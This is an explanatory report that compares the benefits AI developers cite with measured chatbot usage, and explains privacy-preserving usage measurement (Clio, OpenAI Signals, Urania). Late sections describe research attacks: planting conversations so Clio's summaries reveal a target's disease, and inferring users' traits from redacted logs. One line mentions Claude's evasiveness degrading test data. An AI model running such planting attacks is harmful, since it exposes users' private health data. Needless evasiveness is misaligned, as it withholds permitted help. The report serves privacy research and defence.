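# What AI systems are used for, compared with the uses cited to justify them

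## Which uses do developers cite to justify their systems?

Companies that build general-purpose AI systems like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually justify the cost and risk by citing benefits such as cures for diseases, a tutor for every child and faster economic growth. Some of these companies now publish statistics on how people use the systems, and outside researchers collect more. Comparing actual uses with the cited benefits is one way to check the companies' case.

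Two documents from September 2025 show how different the uses developers cite can look from the uses people make of AI. On 23 September, Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, argued in a blog post called *Abundant Intelligence* for building data centres on an enormous scale. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI could maybe "figure out how to cure cancer", or else tutor every student on earth. Nobody wants to choose between those, he argued, so "let's go build". The same month, OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming released a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that three-quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, looking for information, or writing.

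Altman's writing is compatible with the study because he was describing machines that nobody had built yet, while the study covers how ordinary consumers used existing systems. A few hundred cancer researchers could also benefit greatly from a model while accounting for very few of the conversations counted. Comparing the two therefore requires some care and a few terms with fixed definitions.

A *cited use* is a use or benefit that a developer publicly gives as a reason for building, funding or releasing a system. A system's *usage distribution* is the share of its total use that goes to each purpose. These shares depend on the *unit of counting*, which may be messages, conversations, users, computing power, revenue or *tokens*, the small pieces of text that language models process and developers charge for. The unit matters because one programmer who leaves a model working overnight can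 use more tokens than a large number of people asking short questions. Much use also happens outside chatbots. Other companies' software calls a model through an *API*, an interface separate from the developer's own apps, so a bank's customers may be using Claude without knowing it. Anyone can download and run the files of an *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama, and its maker has no record of what people then do with it. A *deployment decision* is a choice about whether to release, keep or withdraw a system or feature, for whom, and with what limits.

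### What each developer promises

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was building tools that might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not do so. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six of the subcommittee's hearings and found that senators tended to drop such caveats. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as his first example.

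OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (January 2026), a report that includes suggestions for policymakers, gives a fuller version of the argument. It starts from the difficulty of modern research. Keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from the discovery of a target to approval in the United States. The report argues that AI can shorten the path from hypothesis to test, and that faster science saves lives. As a sign that this has begun, OpenAI counts about 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on "advanced" science and mathematics, meaning research-oriented questions that take graduate-level knowledge to answer well. The figure doesn't measure what came of the answers. OpenAI doesn't claim that science is a large part of ChatGPT's use. It notes that scientists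 make up about 0.1% of humanity and have an outsized effect on everyone else. If that is right, a small share of use could account for much of the benefit.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) emphasised other uses. The article, by the executive Sarah Friar and dated 31 July, has almost the same title as Altman's post but does not mention cancer. Friar writes that customers want "the support issue resolved, the software shipped, the contract reviewed", or a scientific question answered. She argues for more data centres on the grounds that wider adoption brings in the revenue and feedback to build the next models.

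*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), a long essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's maker Anthropic, describes the benefits of AI. Amodei later summarized the areas it covered as biology, neuroscience, economic development, global peace, and work and meaning (*The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). The 2024 essay opens by explaining why he had said so little about these benefits before. He wrote that companies that dwell on the upside can "come off like propagandists", and that many of the benefits seemed inevitable because market forces would deliver them.

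Amodei has since become more specific, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. The essay argues for slower development, so it uses the promise of cures to support caution as well as continued development. He argued that not building AI would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The first claim fits badly with the 2024 essay, because if the market will deliver the benefits regardless, one company that abstains deprives people of little. His argument then depends mainly on the second claim, about who builds AI first. His most recent statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes legislation and cites medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of life.

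Between those two essays, Anthropic had to persuade investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, picked out the passages on biology from the filing and the founders' letter. The founders expect AI to speed up medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and the major infectious diseases. They report one discovery already made with Claude, a molecular machine that might be useful for gene editing. They also warn that serving the public good partly conflicts with "the natural incentives of a for-profit company". The website for the share sale quotes the letter and has a roadshow video with chapters on three customers: a drug company,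 a consultancy and an insurer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. The shares sold for $81.3 billion, a record according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says artificial general intelligence (AGI) could solve what he calls "root-node problems", such as terrible diseases, short lifespans and the search for new energy sources (quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). AGI is a loosely defined term for a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Google has claimed that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030 (Euronews, 2026).

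Meta's Mark Zuckerberg instead cited personal use in his open letter of July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*. He argued that the larger benefit would come from giving everyone a very capable assistant for their own goals, friendships and creative projects. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, explained in August 2026 why the company had to build powerful AI before others did. The journalist Frank Landymore, in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026), could make no sense of the explanation.

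The speakers were addressing different people, and wanted different things from them:

| Speaker and date | Audience | What the statement supported | Benefits named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI), May 2023 | Legislators | Gradual public release | Climate change, cancer |
| Amodei (Anthropic), October 2024 | Public | A hopeful picture to set beside the risks | Health, growth, peace, meaning |
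| Zuckerberg (Meta), July 2025 | Public | Building superintelligence for individuals | Personal goals, friendship, creativity |
| Altman (OpenAI), September 2025 | Public | Very large data centres | Cancer, tutoring |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | Policymakers | Policies that favour AI in science | Faster research |
| Friar (OpenAI), July 2026 | Customers, investors | Spending on infrastructure | Business tasks, some science |
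| Anthropic's founders, October 2026 | Investors | Sale of shares | Cures, science, growth |
| Amodei (Anthropic), November 2026 | Public, legislators | New legislation | Medicine, science, less poverty |

### Four kinds of justification

These statements combine four kinds of reason, each of which requires different evidence to evaluate: future breakthroughs, current benefits to users, revenue that pays for research, and lessons developers can learn only by releasing their systems.

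What people type into a chatbot this year is weak evidence about whether AI will cure cancer. The evidence for breakthroughs is results such as approved drugs, checked proofs and working power plants, each with some account of what AI contributed. These results can take years. If a drug takes 10 to 15 years from target to approval, as OpenAI reports, then Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years for most major diseases assumes either that researchers already have the targets or that AI will shorten the clinical trials too. Still, people can check his forecast between 2031 and 2036. Altman's sentence about cancer contains an "if" and a "maybe" but no date, although The Independent headlined its article *ChatGPT boss predicts when AI could cure cancer*. The newspaper noted that AI had by then improved diagnosis and sped up drug research but had not cured any disease outright, and that cancer is hundreds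 of diseases.

Usage data matters far more to claims that a system helps people today. If a company says that its chatbot tutors students or saves office workers time, the first thing to check is the share of use that goes to studying or office work. That share doesn't show whether the chatbot helped, since a student who asks for an essay may learn nothing. Evidence of benefit has to come from trials that compare people with and without the system, from surveys, or from estimates of consumer surplus, which is what the product is worth to users beyond what they pay. Altman proposed a test of this sort when OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. He wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel their lives were better for it. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would discontinue the service. A well-run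 survey could settle whether users feel that way, but it could not settle most of the promises in the table.

The argument from revenue differs in requiring only that somebody pays for the use. A horoscope counts as much as a contract review if it brings in the same money. Friar describes a cycle in which better models bring more customers, customers bring revenue, and revenue and outside capital pay for better models. In *Sora update #1*, Altman wrote more bluntly that people were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, many for tiny audiences, and that the company would "have to somehow make money" from them. Testing the argument requires company accounts that show which products earn more than they cost to run, how much of the surplus goes to research, and what the research is for. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz calculates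 that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, which would mean that customers have covered most of its spending so far. On his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI. That may eventually lead to cures, but it is at least one step further away from them than "revenue pays for medical research" would suggest.

The case for learning from release goes back at least to Altman's 2023 testimony. He told senators the choice was between giving people and institutions time to get used to the technology and building something very powerful in secret, then "dropping it on the world all at once". Leach calls this a false dichotomy because it leaves out the option of not building the technology. It also leaves out release to a small group. A dated record of what a developer learned after release, and could not have learned from testing or a limited trial, would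 support this kind of claim. Sora is a small example. Soon after its launch, Altman announced more control for the owners of copyrighted characters and wrote that with a product out "we can do more than just theorize". OpenAI did change course, but by Altman's own account the company had discussed the matter at length before launch, so it is hard to tell how much of the lesson required release to the whole public.

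Some justifications don't mention a use. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the Senate that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" and that the United States had to preserve its lead. Amodei's point about authoritarian powers is the same kind of justification, as is any argument that a company must be first. Data on how people use AI can't be evidence for or against these justifications, because they are claims about what rivals will do.

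### Which claims to compare

Developers cite everyday help as well as promises about cancer, and OpenAI did so in the usage study. About 70% of consumer use had nothing to do with work, which the company presented as good news. It said that ChatGPT creates economic value "through both personal and professional use", some of it in forms that GDP misses, and that access to AI "should be treated as a basic right". At an event the day after the study came out, the audience could hear both kinds of justification within a few minutes. OpenAI's host introduced the study by saying that the company builds AI to solve the hardest problems, and listed scientific discoveries, healthcare, education and productivity.

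"Personal benefit" is too broad to treat as a cited use, because almost anything a person chooses to do with a chatbot would fit it, and the comparison could never count against the developer. OpenAI had already seen the study's figures when it praised everyday use, so those figures cannot test that praise. Altman's 2023 remarks to the Senate came before the study, so comparing them with its figures is fairer, but they concern breakthroughs, which the study covers very little.

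Leach comes closest to counting the claims made to legislators, having coded 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses statement by statement. The paper identifies three themes, that AI has tremendous benefits, is inevitable, and serves American values, but it gives representative quotations and no tallies. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared *Machines of Loving Grace* with an essay that Altman had published a few weeks earlier. Barkett found the same rhetorical moves in both, such as admitting risks while remaining optimistic overall and presenting the company as indispensable. This was a close reading of two texts, and one would expect the largest claims to appear in chief executives' essays about the future of humanity.

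Climate is the only subject with solid figures. *The AI Climate Hoax*, by the energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026), examined over 150 claims that AI will help the climate and sorted them by the type of AI and the evidence offered. Only 26% cited published academic papers and 36% cited nothing; the rest cited sources such as corporate reports and press articles. Environmental campaign groups commissioned the work, and the sample includes claims from bodies such as the International Energy Agency as well as from developers. One of the groups, the Green Web Foundation, announced in *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* that 74% of the claims were "unproven". That figure is the share of claims that did not cite an academic paper, and some of them may still be true.

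According to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi also found that most of the claimed climate benefits relate to "traditional" AI, which is older and uses less power, and not to the consumer chatbots behind much of the new demand for energy. The benefits of one kind of system were being used to justify another. The same could happen in medicine if a company defended a chatbot by citing a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Developers can reply that a general-purpose model has many uses, so the model that plans a dinner may also help to plan an experiment. Whether this reply works depends on which model did the medical work.

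Nobody seems to have counted the benefits that AI developers claim in speeches, blog posts and share prospectuses, so it is not known what fraction of their claims are about curing diseases and what fraction are about saving time on tasks like email. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) counts the benefits cited by US government agencies, which have to list their AI systems and describe what they gain from them. A keyword search of 2,821 answers from 2025 found efficiency terms such as "faster", "workload" and "streamline" in 44.7% of them, accuracy or consistency in 15.0%, safety or security in 6.1%, access to services in 5.7%, and equity or fairness in 0.5%. A keyword search cannot distinguish measured savings from hoped-for ones, and the agencies are mostly describing tools for their own offices, but the same method would work on developers' claims and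 would not be hard to apply.

Without such a count, it is probably fairest to judge each claim by the decision it was meant to support. Altman offered cancer and tutoring as reasons to build 10 gigawatts of data centres, so the relevant evidence is how the computing power is used once they are running, and conversations are a poor guide to that. OpenAI's claim of personal benefit is a reason to keep a consumer chatbot open to everyone, so the right evidence is what ordinary people do with the chatbot and whether it does them any good.

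## How is AI use measured without people reading the conversations?

Companies that run chatbots keep *usage logs*, which record what users typed and what the system returned. Nobody could read millions of conversations a day, and many contain things users would not tell a stranger. The companies therefore use language models to analyze the logs, and they publish only totals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use different methods, each of which makes some uses easier to see than others. Most outside researchers have no access to the logs, so they ask volunteers for their chat histories.

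### Clio: groups found in the data

Anthropic's tool, Clio, set the pattern for several later ones. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the language and what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other personal details.
2. A second program turns each description of a request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
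3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the conversations into groups with similar embeddings. There can be thousands of groups.
4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each group, compares them with some from other groups, and writes a title and a short summary.
6. Another model scores each summary for privacy, from 1 (it could identify a person) to 5 (it identifies nobody). Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.
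7. Clio gathers the groups under broader headings, and those under broader ones still.

The paper shows Clio's results on WildChat, a public set of about a million conversations that researchers collected by offering free access to OpenAI's models. One person asked how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model. Clio filed this under guidance on developing language models, then under machine learning, and then under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A request for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" ended up under the same top heading, so most of the information is in the narrow groups.

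To test the method, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, against 5% for random guessing. The test was easier than real use in that the testers gave Clio the list of 20 topics to sort its small groups into, though it had formed those groups unaided. When Clio created its own broad headings, it put most of the software questions together but placed many questions about geopolitics under a heading on explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. On another set of conversations, about harmful subjects, accuracy with the list fell to 84%. The paper attributes the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the test conversations worse.

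Anthropic's staff did read some real conversations to validate Clio. They compared 200 with Clio's descriptions and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. The inaccurate descriptions usually left out some of the topics in a long conversation. Conversations with several topics also affect the measured share of each use, because Clio puts each conversation in only one group. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics.

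The sampling method also affects the shares. Anthropic sometimes samples Claude's replies at random and keeps one per conversation, which makes long conversations more likely to be included. At other times it samples conversations directly, which gives each one the same chance. Neither method is wrong, but the first would give a higher share to uses that involve a lot of back-and-forth, such as programming.

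According to the same guidance, the size of a group means little. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Clio may split one kind of request into two groups if the model happens to describe it in two ways, and it merges groups that are too small to publish, so a single heading can cover unrelated activities. Summaries also tend to "assume the worst", so legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will report a problem in every one unless the question allows the answer "nothing". Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to estimate how common a use is, and Clio's groups to see what each category contains.

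Tamkin and colleagues explain that when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts and read the conversations. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that the tool gives employees no access to raw conversations, which is true of its research use but not of these searches for misuse.

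### OpenAI: categories fixed in advance

OpenAI's September 2025 study of ChatGPT used fixed categories, which Anthropic now recommends for counting. OpenAI has since turned the work into a regular series of statistics, and anyone can download and reuse the data in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026).

The process starts with a sample of messages. OpenAI's systems for recording messages have changed over time, so an unweighted sample could contain too many from some days and too few from others. According to OpenAI's *Data dictionary*, the company weights each day's messages so that the day's share of the sample matches its share of that month's messages. No weight is above 1.5, so the effect is small.

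Next, software removes personal details. OpenAI's tool for this is called Privacy Filter. OpenAI describes a model of that name that labels the private parts of a text in a single pass, so that other software can mask them. The model tries to distinguish a private person's details from public information, which a simple search for names would not do.

*Classifiers* then label what is left. These are language models with written instructions that list the categories and explain what belongs in each. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), OpenAI runs five classifiers, with up to 333 possible labels each, and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. The researchers see the labels but never the messages.

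The instructions strongly affect how conversations are classified. If a student pastes in an essay question and asks for a finished answer, the request might be labelled tutoring under one set of instructions, because it concerns schoolwork, and writing under another, because the output is an essay. Tutoring is one of the uses Altman cited to justify his data centres, so the wording of a category could change how well the company's claims seem to match its data.

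To find out whether a classifier follows its instructions, researchers compare its labels with those of people who read the same text. OpenAI did this for the 2025 study with messages from WildChat, which people could read because they were already public. The simple percentage of matches is misleading when one category is much larger than the others. If 70% of messages have nothing to do with work, a program that labels every message "not work" will match a perfect human labeller 70% of the time. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

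κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a person and a classifier each label 70% of messages "not work", they will agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Actual agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Human labellers also disagree with each other, since a request for a polite email might be for an employer or a landlord.

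Agreement on WildChat may not carry over to other chatbots. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat has more casual and creative conversations. ChatGPT's users may be more like WildChat's than Claude's are, but a check on public data can't establish that.

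For the 2025 study, OpenAI also linked part of its user sample to data on jobs and education. It did this in a secure environment that gave researchers totals for groups of users but no individual records. A company can use this method to report which occupations use a chatbot for writing without looking up what any individual wrote. That part of the analysis excludes users without a matching record, so its results describe only people whose jobs are on record.

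### Urania: adding noise to the counts

Clio and OpenAI's classifiers protect privacy with several layers of precautions, but there is no proof that these will work. OpenAI also adds random noise to its published Signals data, which gives a privacy guarantee for single messages. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system built entirely around guarantees of this kind, which are based on *differential privacy*.

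Take two collections of conversations, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra conversation. Let M be the procedure that turns a collection into published results, with some randomness in it, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

whichever of the two collections is D. In words, the procedure must be almost as likely to publish any given result without your conversation as with it. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much "almost" allows, and smaller is more private. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

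Suppose a sample contains four conversations about a rare illness, or five if Ana's is included. The procedure adds a random whole number to the count before publishing it. Zero is the most likely number, and numbers further from zero, positive or negative, are less likely. With ε = 1, the procedure will publish "5" about 46% of the time if Ana's conversation is in the sample and 17% of the time if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that her conversation was in the sample should raise that to 73% after seeing a 5. With ε = 0.1, they should raise it to only about 52%.

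The noise makes small counts unreliable. At ε = 0.1 it is typically around 14 in either direction, so a true count of 5 could easily come out as 15 or −8. The noise that hides Ana therefore also hides whether anybody asked about her illness. Figures for common uses stay accurate, because a count of 5,000 would hardly change.

Like Clio, Urania starts with descriptions and embeddings. Its grouping algorithm has noise built in and returns only the centre of each group. Urania then adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is below a minimum. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five words from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the word counts, and a final model writes the summary from the most frequent words. This model is never given a conversation, so users can't type instructions that make it reveal someone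 else's details.

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on public chats and checked how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The middle columns below come from adding up the parts of their privacy settings.

| Setting | Total ε | Largest allowed ratio (e^ε) | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
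| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 150 | 8% |

With no noise, Urania kept 91%. The "high privacy" setting loses nearly all the topics and still allows a ratio of about 150, compared with 1.1 for ε = 0.1. The ratio is a worst case, and actual leaks are likely to be much smaller. Language models asked to compare the summaries preferred Urania's to the non-private ones 62 to 70% of the time, but when they scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

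A larger dataset makes much stronger privacy protection possible. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They report a total ε of at most 0.04 for all their statistics, which is an allowed ratio of 1.04. They had around 800 groups with some 2,500 conversations per group, compared with a target of about 150 in the earlier test, so they could add much more noise. They also left out conversations that fitted none of their categories, so their results compare kinds of image use but don't give each one's share of the total.

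Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, and a person may have many. If 50 of Ana's conversations are in the sample, the effective ε for her is up to 50 times as large. At 0.04 per conversation, it could reach 2, which gives a ratio of 7.4. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem. *SHIP* (2026), which tests five methods with strict guarantees, also reports that most existing work handles only one attribute at a time. Such a method can report how many conversations are in Spanish and how many are about the law, but not how many are both.

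### Finding categories or fixing them

The main advantage of finding categories in the data is that nobody has to think of them beforehand. Clio's 2024 analysis of Claude conversations found groups of people asking Claude to interpret their dreams and others asking it to act as game master for tabletop role-playing. A company listing the likely uses of an office assistant might have missed both. Clio also found kinds of misuse that no single conversation would have revealed.

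Fixed categories are better for counting. The same instructions can label this month's messages and last year's, so a change in a category's share is more likely to reflect a change in use. A company can also test a cited use such as tutoring directly, by defining it and counting it. But messages that fit no category end up under "other" or in the nearest category, and readers can't tell how much of a category is made up of them. The company making the claim also usually writes the definition, which is a little awkward. Publishing the instructions helps, because others can then see what the company counted as tutoring and try the same instructions on public data.

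Neither approach is good at finding scientific breakthroughs. If 20 cancer researchers appeared in a sample of a million conversations, Clio would probably discard their conversations or merge them into a larger group about biology. A classifier could label their messages if someone had written a category for cancer research, but the published tables would omit the figure because they require at least 100 users. The noise Urania adds could hide so small a group.

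The approaches are merging. The Gemini image study sorted conversations into five fixed categories and used Urania to find groups within each. It also applied 21 yes-or-no questions to every conversation, such as whether the user wanted to remove an object from a picture. Clio now accepts multiple-choice questions as well as open ones.

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups ask their own questions through the tool, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and teams at Stanford and Oxford. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations and was free to publish findings that Anthropic would not like. The researchers never saw the conversations, which made mistakes hard to catch. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's bad wording had produced misleading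 summaries. Both the company and the researchers might miss a subtler error in a question.

### Panels and donated histories

Researchers who want to check the text themselves need users who agree to share it. In an *opt-in panel*, people let researchers collect their conversations, usually for money. One way to build a panel is data donation, in which a chatbot user downloads the archive the company provides, uploads it to the researchers and fills in a survey. One upload can cover years of conversations, back to when the person opened the account.

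For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) recruited ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through Clickworker, a commercial crowdwork site. In February 2026, participants donated their complete ChatGPT histories and gave their age bracket, gender and country. The researchers paid them more than the local minimum wage. They collected 1.24 million messages, and their main analysis covers 1,057 people. Of these, 212 people in India also donated their Google search and YouTube histories.

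Unlike company statistics, donated data shows researchers who the user is and lets them follow the same person over time, compare chatbot use with searches, and read messages to check whether a classifier got them wrong. It is also more reliable than surveys that depend on people's memories of their own use. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, collected 140,000 prompts from 52 people and found that the participants underestimated how often they asked a chatbot to make personal judgments or decisions for them. Tucker-Ray and colleagues add that survey panels increasingly contain answers from AI agents posing as people.

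Panels are skewed by who joins them. People with conversations they would hate to show anyone are presumably the least likely to donate, so panels probably undercount sexual, medical and illegal uses. Recruiting through a crowdwork site misses people who don't do online piecework, including most of those with well-paid jobs. Of the 212 Indian donors who shared their search histories, 174 were men and only 18 were 45 or older. Zaman and Garimella also excluded people with ten or fewer messages because there would be too little to analyse, but people who try a chatbot twice and give up are also evidence of how useful it is. The 52 donors in the study by Cheng and colleagues had written an average of 2,700 prompts each. Donated archives also omit any chats their owners had deleted.

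Researchers can correct for age or country by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but this doesn't correct for people who stay out of a panel because their conversations are embarrassing. If the women over 45 who join are the ones with nothing to hide, counting each of them five times will make the total look more representative without adding the missing conversations.

WildChat has a related problem, because its users were people who wanted free access to OpenAI's models and found their way to a website for AI enthusiasts. This shows in the conversations, where Clio's analysis found large numbers of requests for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney.

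### Can the results expose someone?

Donated histories are riskier to share than totals, even without names. Zaman and Garimella tested the risk by removing messages in which people stated details such as their age, gender, religion or family role, then asking Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, to guess the writers' characteristics from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of each group's members that the model finds. The first 5% of a person's history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

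The errors followed stereotypes. The model mistook half of the women for men and about half of the Pakistanis for people from elsewhere, often Americans or Britons, and it identified nobody aged 45 or over correctly. The result for country is perhaps less impressive than it looks, since someone who writes in Portuguese is quite likely to be Brazilian. Some names of places and organisations may also have stayed in the text, because the paper's introduction says the researchers removed them, but its methods section mentions them only in connection with a separate count of personal disclosures. Gender is harder to infer from a language or a city, though.

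Better redaction would not remove the clues to a person's identity that lie in what they ask about and how they write. The practical remedy is to restrict who gets whole histories and to publish totals. Cheng and colleagues built a donation tool with privacy protections that also shows donors an analysis of their own use. European regulators' draft guidelines on anonymisation, which Anthropic uses as a standard for its releases, set a test that a redacted history could easily fail: whether the data allow a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

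Group summaries leak much less, but they can still leak. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. Software sorted the conversations into 54 groups, 52 of which contained planted strings. When the summaries quoted example conversations, those for 50 of the 52 groups revealed at least one string. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and masking anything that looked like an email address, phone number or planted string eliminated the leaks.

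The experiment's design nearly guarantees both results. A summary that quotes a conversation will repeat an email address in it, and a filter built to match the planted strings will catch them. Clio's summaries are supposed to paraphrase, so the 50 out of 52 is weak evidence about Clio. The experiment is more useful for measuring what is lost by setting a minimum group size, which reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32.

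Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz attacked a local copy of Clio. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and tries to find out which disease they discussed with the chatbot. The attacker plants conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the summary reveal the disease. The researchers tested this on 100 invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 from WildChat. With Claude models running the copy, the attacker named the right disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing from the known facts alone. With other companies' models, the figure ranged from 42% to 81%. (The paper's summary gives "up to 65%", which matches none of these figures.) A more cautious version of the attack, in which the attacker knew five symptoms, extracted a disease from 163 summaries, and Clio's privacy check flagged none of them.

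More data made the attack much harder. With 100,000 conversations, an attacker who knew five symptoms and guessed only when confident could expose 2 of the 100 targets, though those guesses were always right. Annamalai and colleagues consider even that a serious breach. They found that Urania's noise made the guesses less accurate. At ε = 25, a very weak privacy setting, between 15% and 51% of confident guesses were correct, compared with 100% against Clio.

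Anthropic replied that planting conversations is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Random selection seems to me the stronger point, because the target's conversation would also have to be selected, and the experiments always included it. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, a 2% success rate becomes 1 in 50,000, even if the attacker gets every planted conversation into the sample. The danger to any one person is then very small, but it grows with the share of traffic Anthropic samples.

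Before releasing the 2026 data, Anthropic had privacy researchers at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the published summaries. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project by the distinctive wording of its summary. They didn't test attacks that use planted conversations. Anthropic plans to reduce distinctive wording in the summaries, to run Imperial's linking method on future releases itself, and to raise the minimum number of users per group "substantially". Higher minimums should make both linking and planting attacks harder, but they will also remove more small groups from the data, including any made up of scientists working on a rare disease.

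## What do people use general chatbots for?

People use general chatbots mostly for practical advice, finding information and writing, and about two-thirds of what they ask ChatGPT is unrelated to work. The largest public record of this use is OpenAI Signals, the company's series of ChatGPT statistics. Its third version, released on 26 October 2026, covers July 2024 to September 2026. For each month, OpenAI's classifiers sorted 1 million messages from adults by topic and by whether they were for work. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), published by the online advertising news site PPC Land, reviews all 24 spreadsheets.

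| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing (including editing and translation) | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Everything else | 24.3% | 37.1% |
| *Related to work (any topic)* | 51.6% | 32.2% |

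The "everything else" row covers messages outside the four topics above it. More than half of these are now from people looking for information, and they make up about a fifth of all messages, according to *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026). The rest, roughly one in six of all messages, cover small talk, relationships, games and role-play, questions about ChatGPT itself, and anything the classifier could not place.

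Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025, mainly because writing's share shrank, while its own rose by only two percentage points. The category also covers tasks as different as fixing a tap, revising for an exam and planning a workout.

With a million messages a month, chance would move a 30% share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The larger uncertainty comes from how OpenAI defines the categories and whose messages it leaves out.

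OpenAI instructs its classifier to label whether a message seems likely to be related to "work/employment". The instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. Non-work includes tax returns, school essays and letters to a child's doctor, as well as horoscopes. The classifier doesn't receive the user's occupation, so if a biology teacher asks how photosynthesis works, it can use only that message and the few before it to infer whether the question is for work.

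According to *Signals individual data*, OpenAI's web page for the statistics, they cover only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage themselves. They exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, so they probably understate business and technical use. OpenAI also leaves out people under 18, people who have deleted their accounts and people who don't let the company train models on their conversations. In the first version, according to its documentation, OpenAI also excluded banned accounts, which must remove some of the worst misuse.

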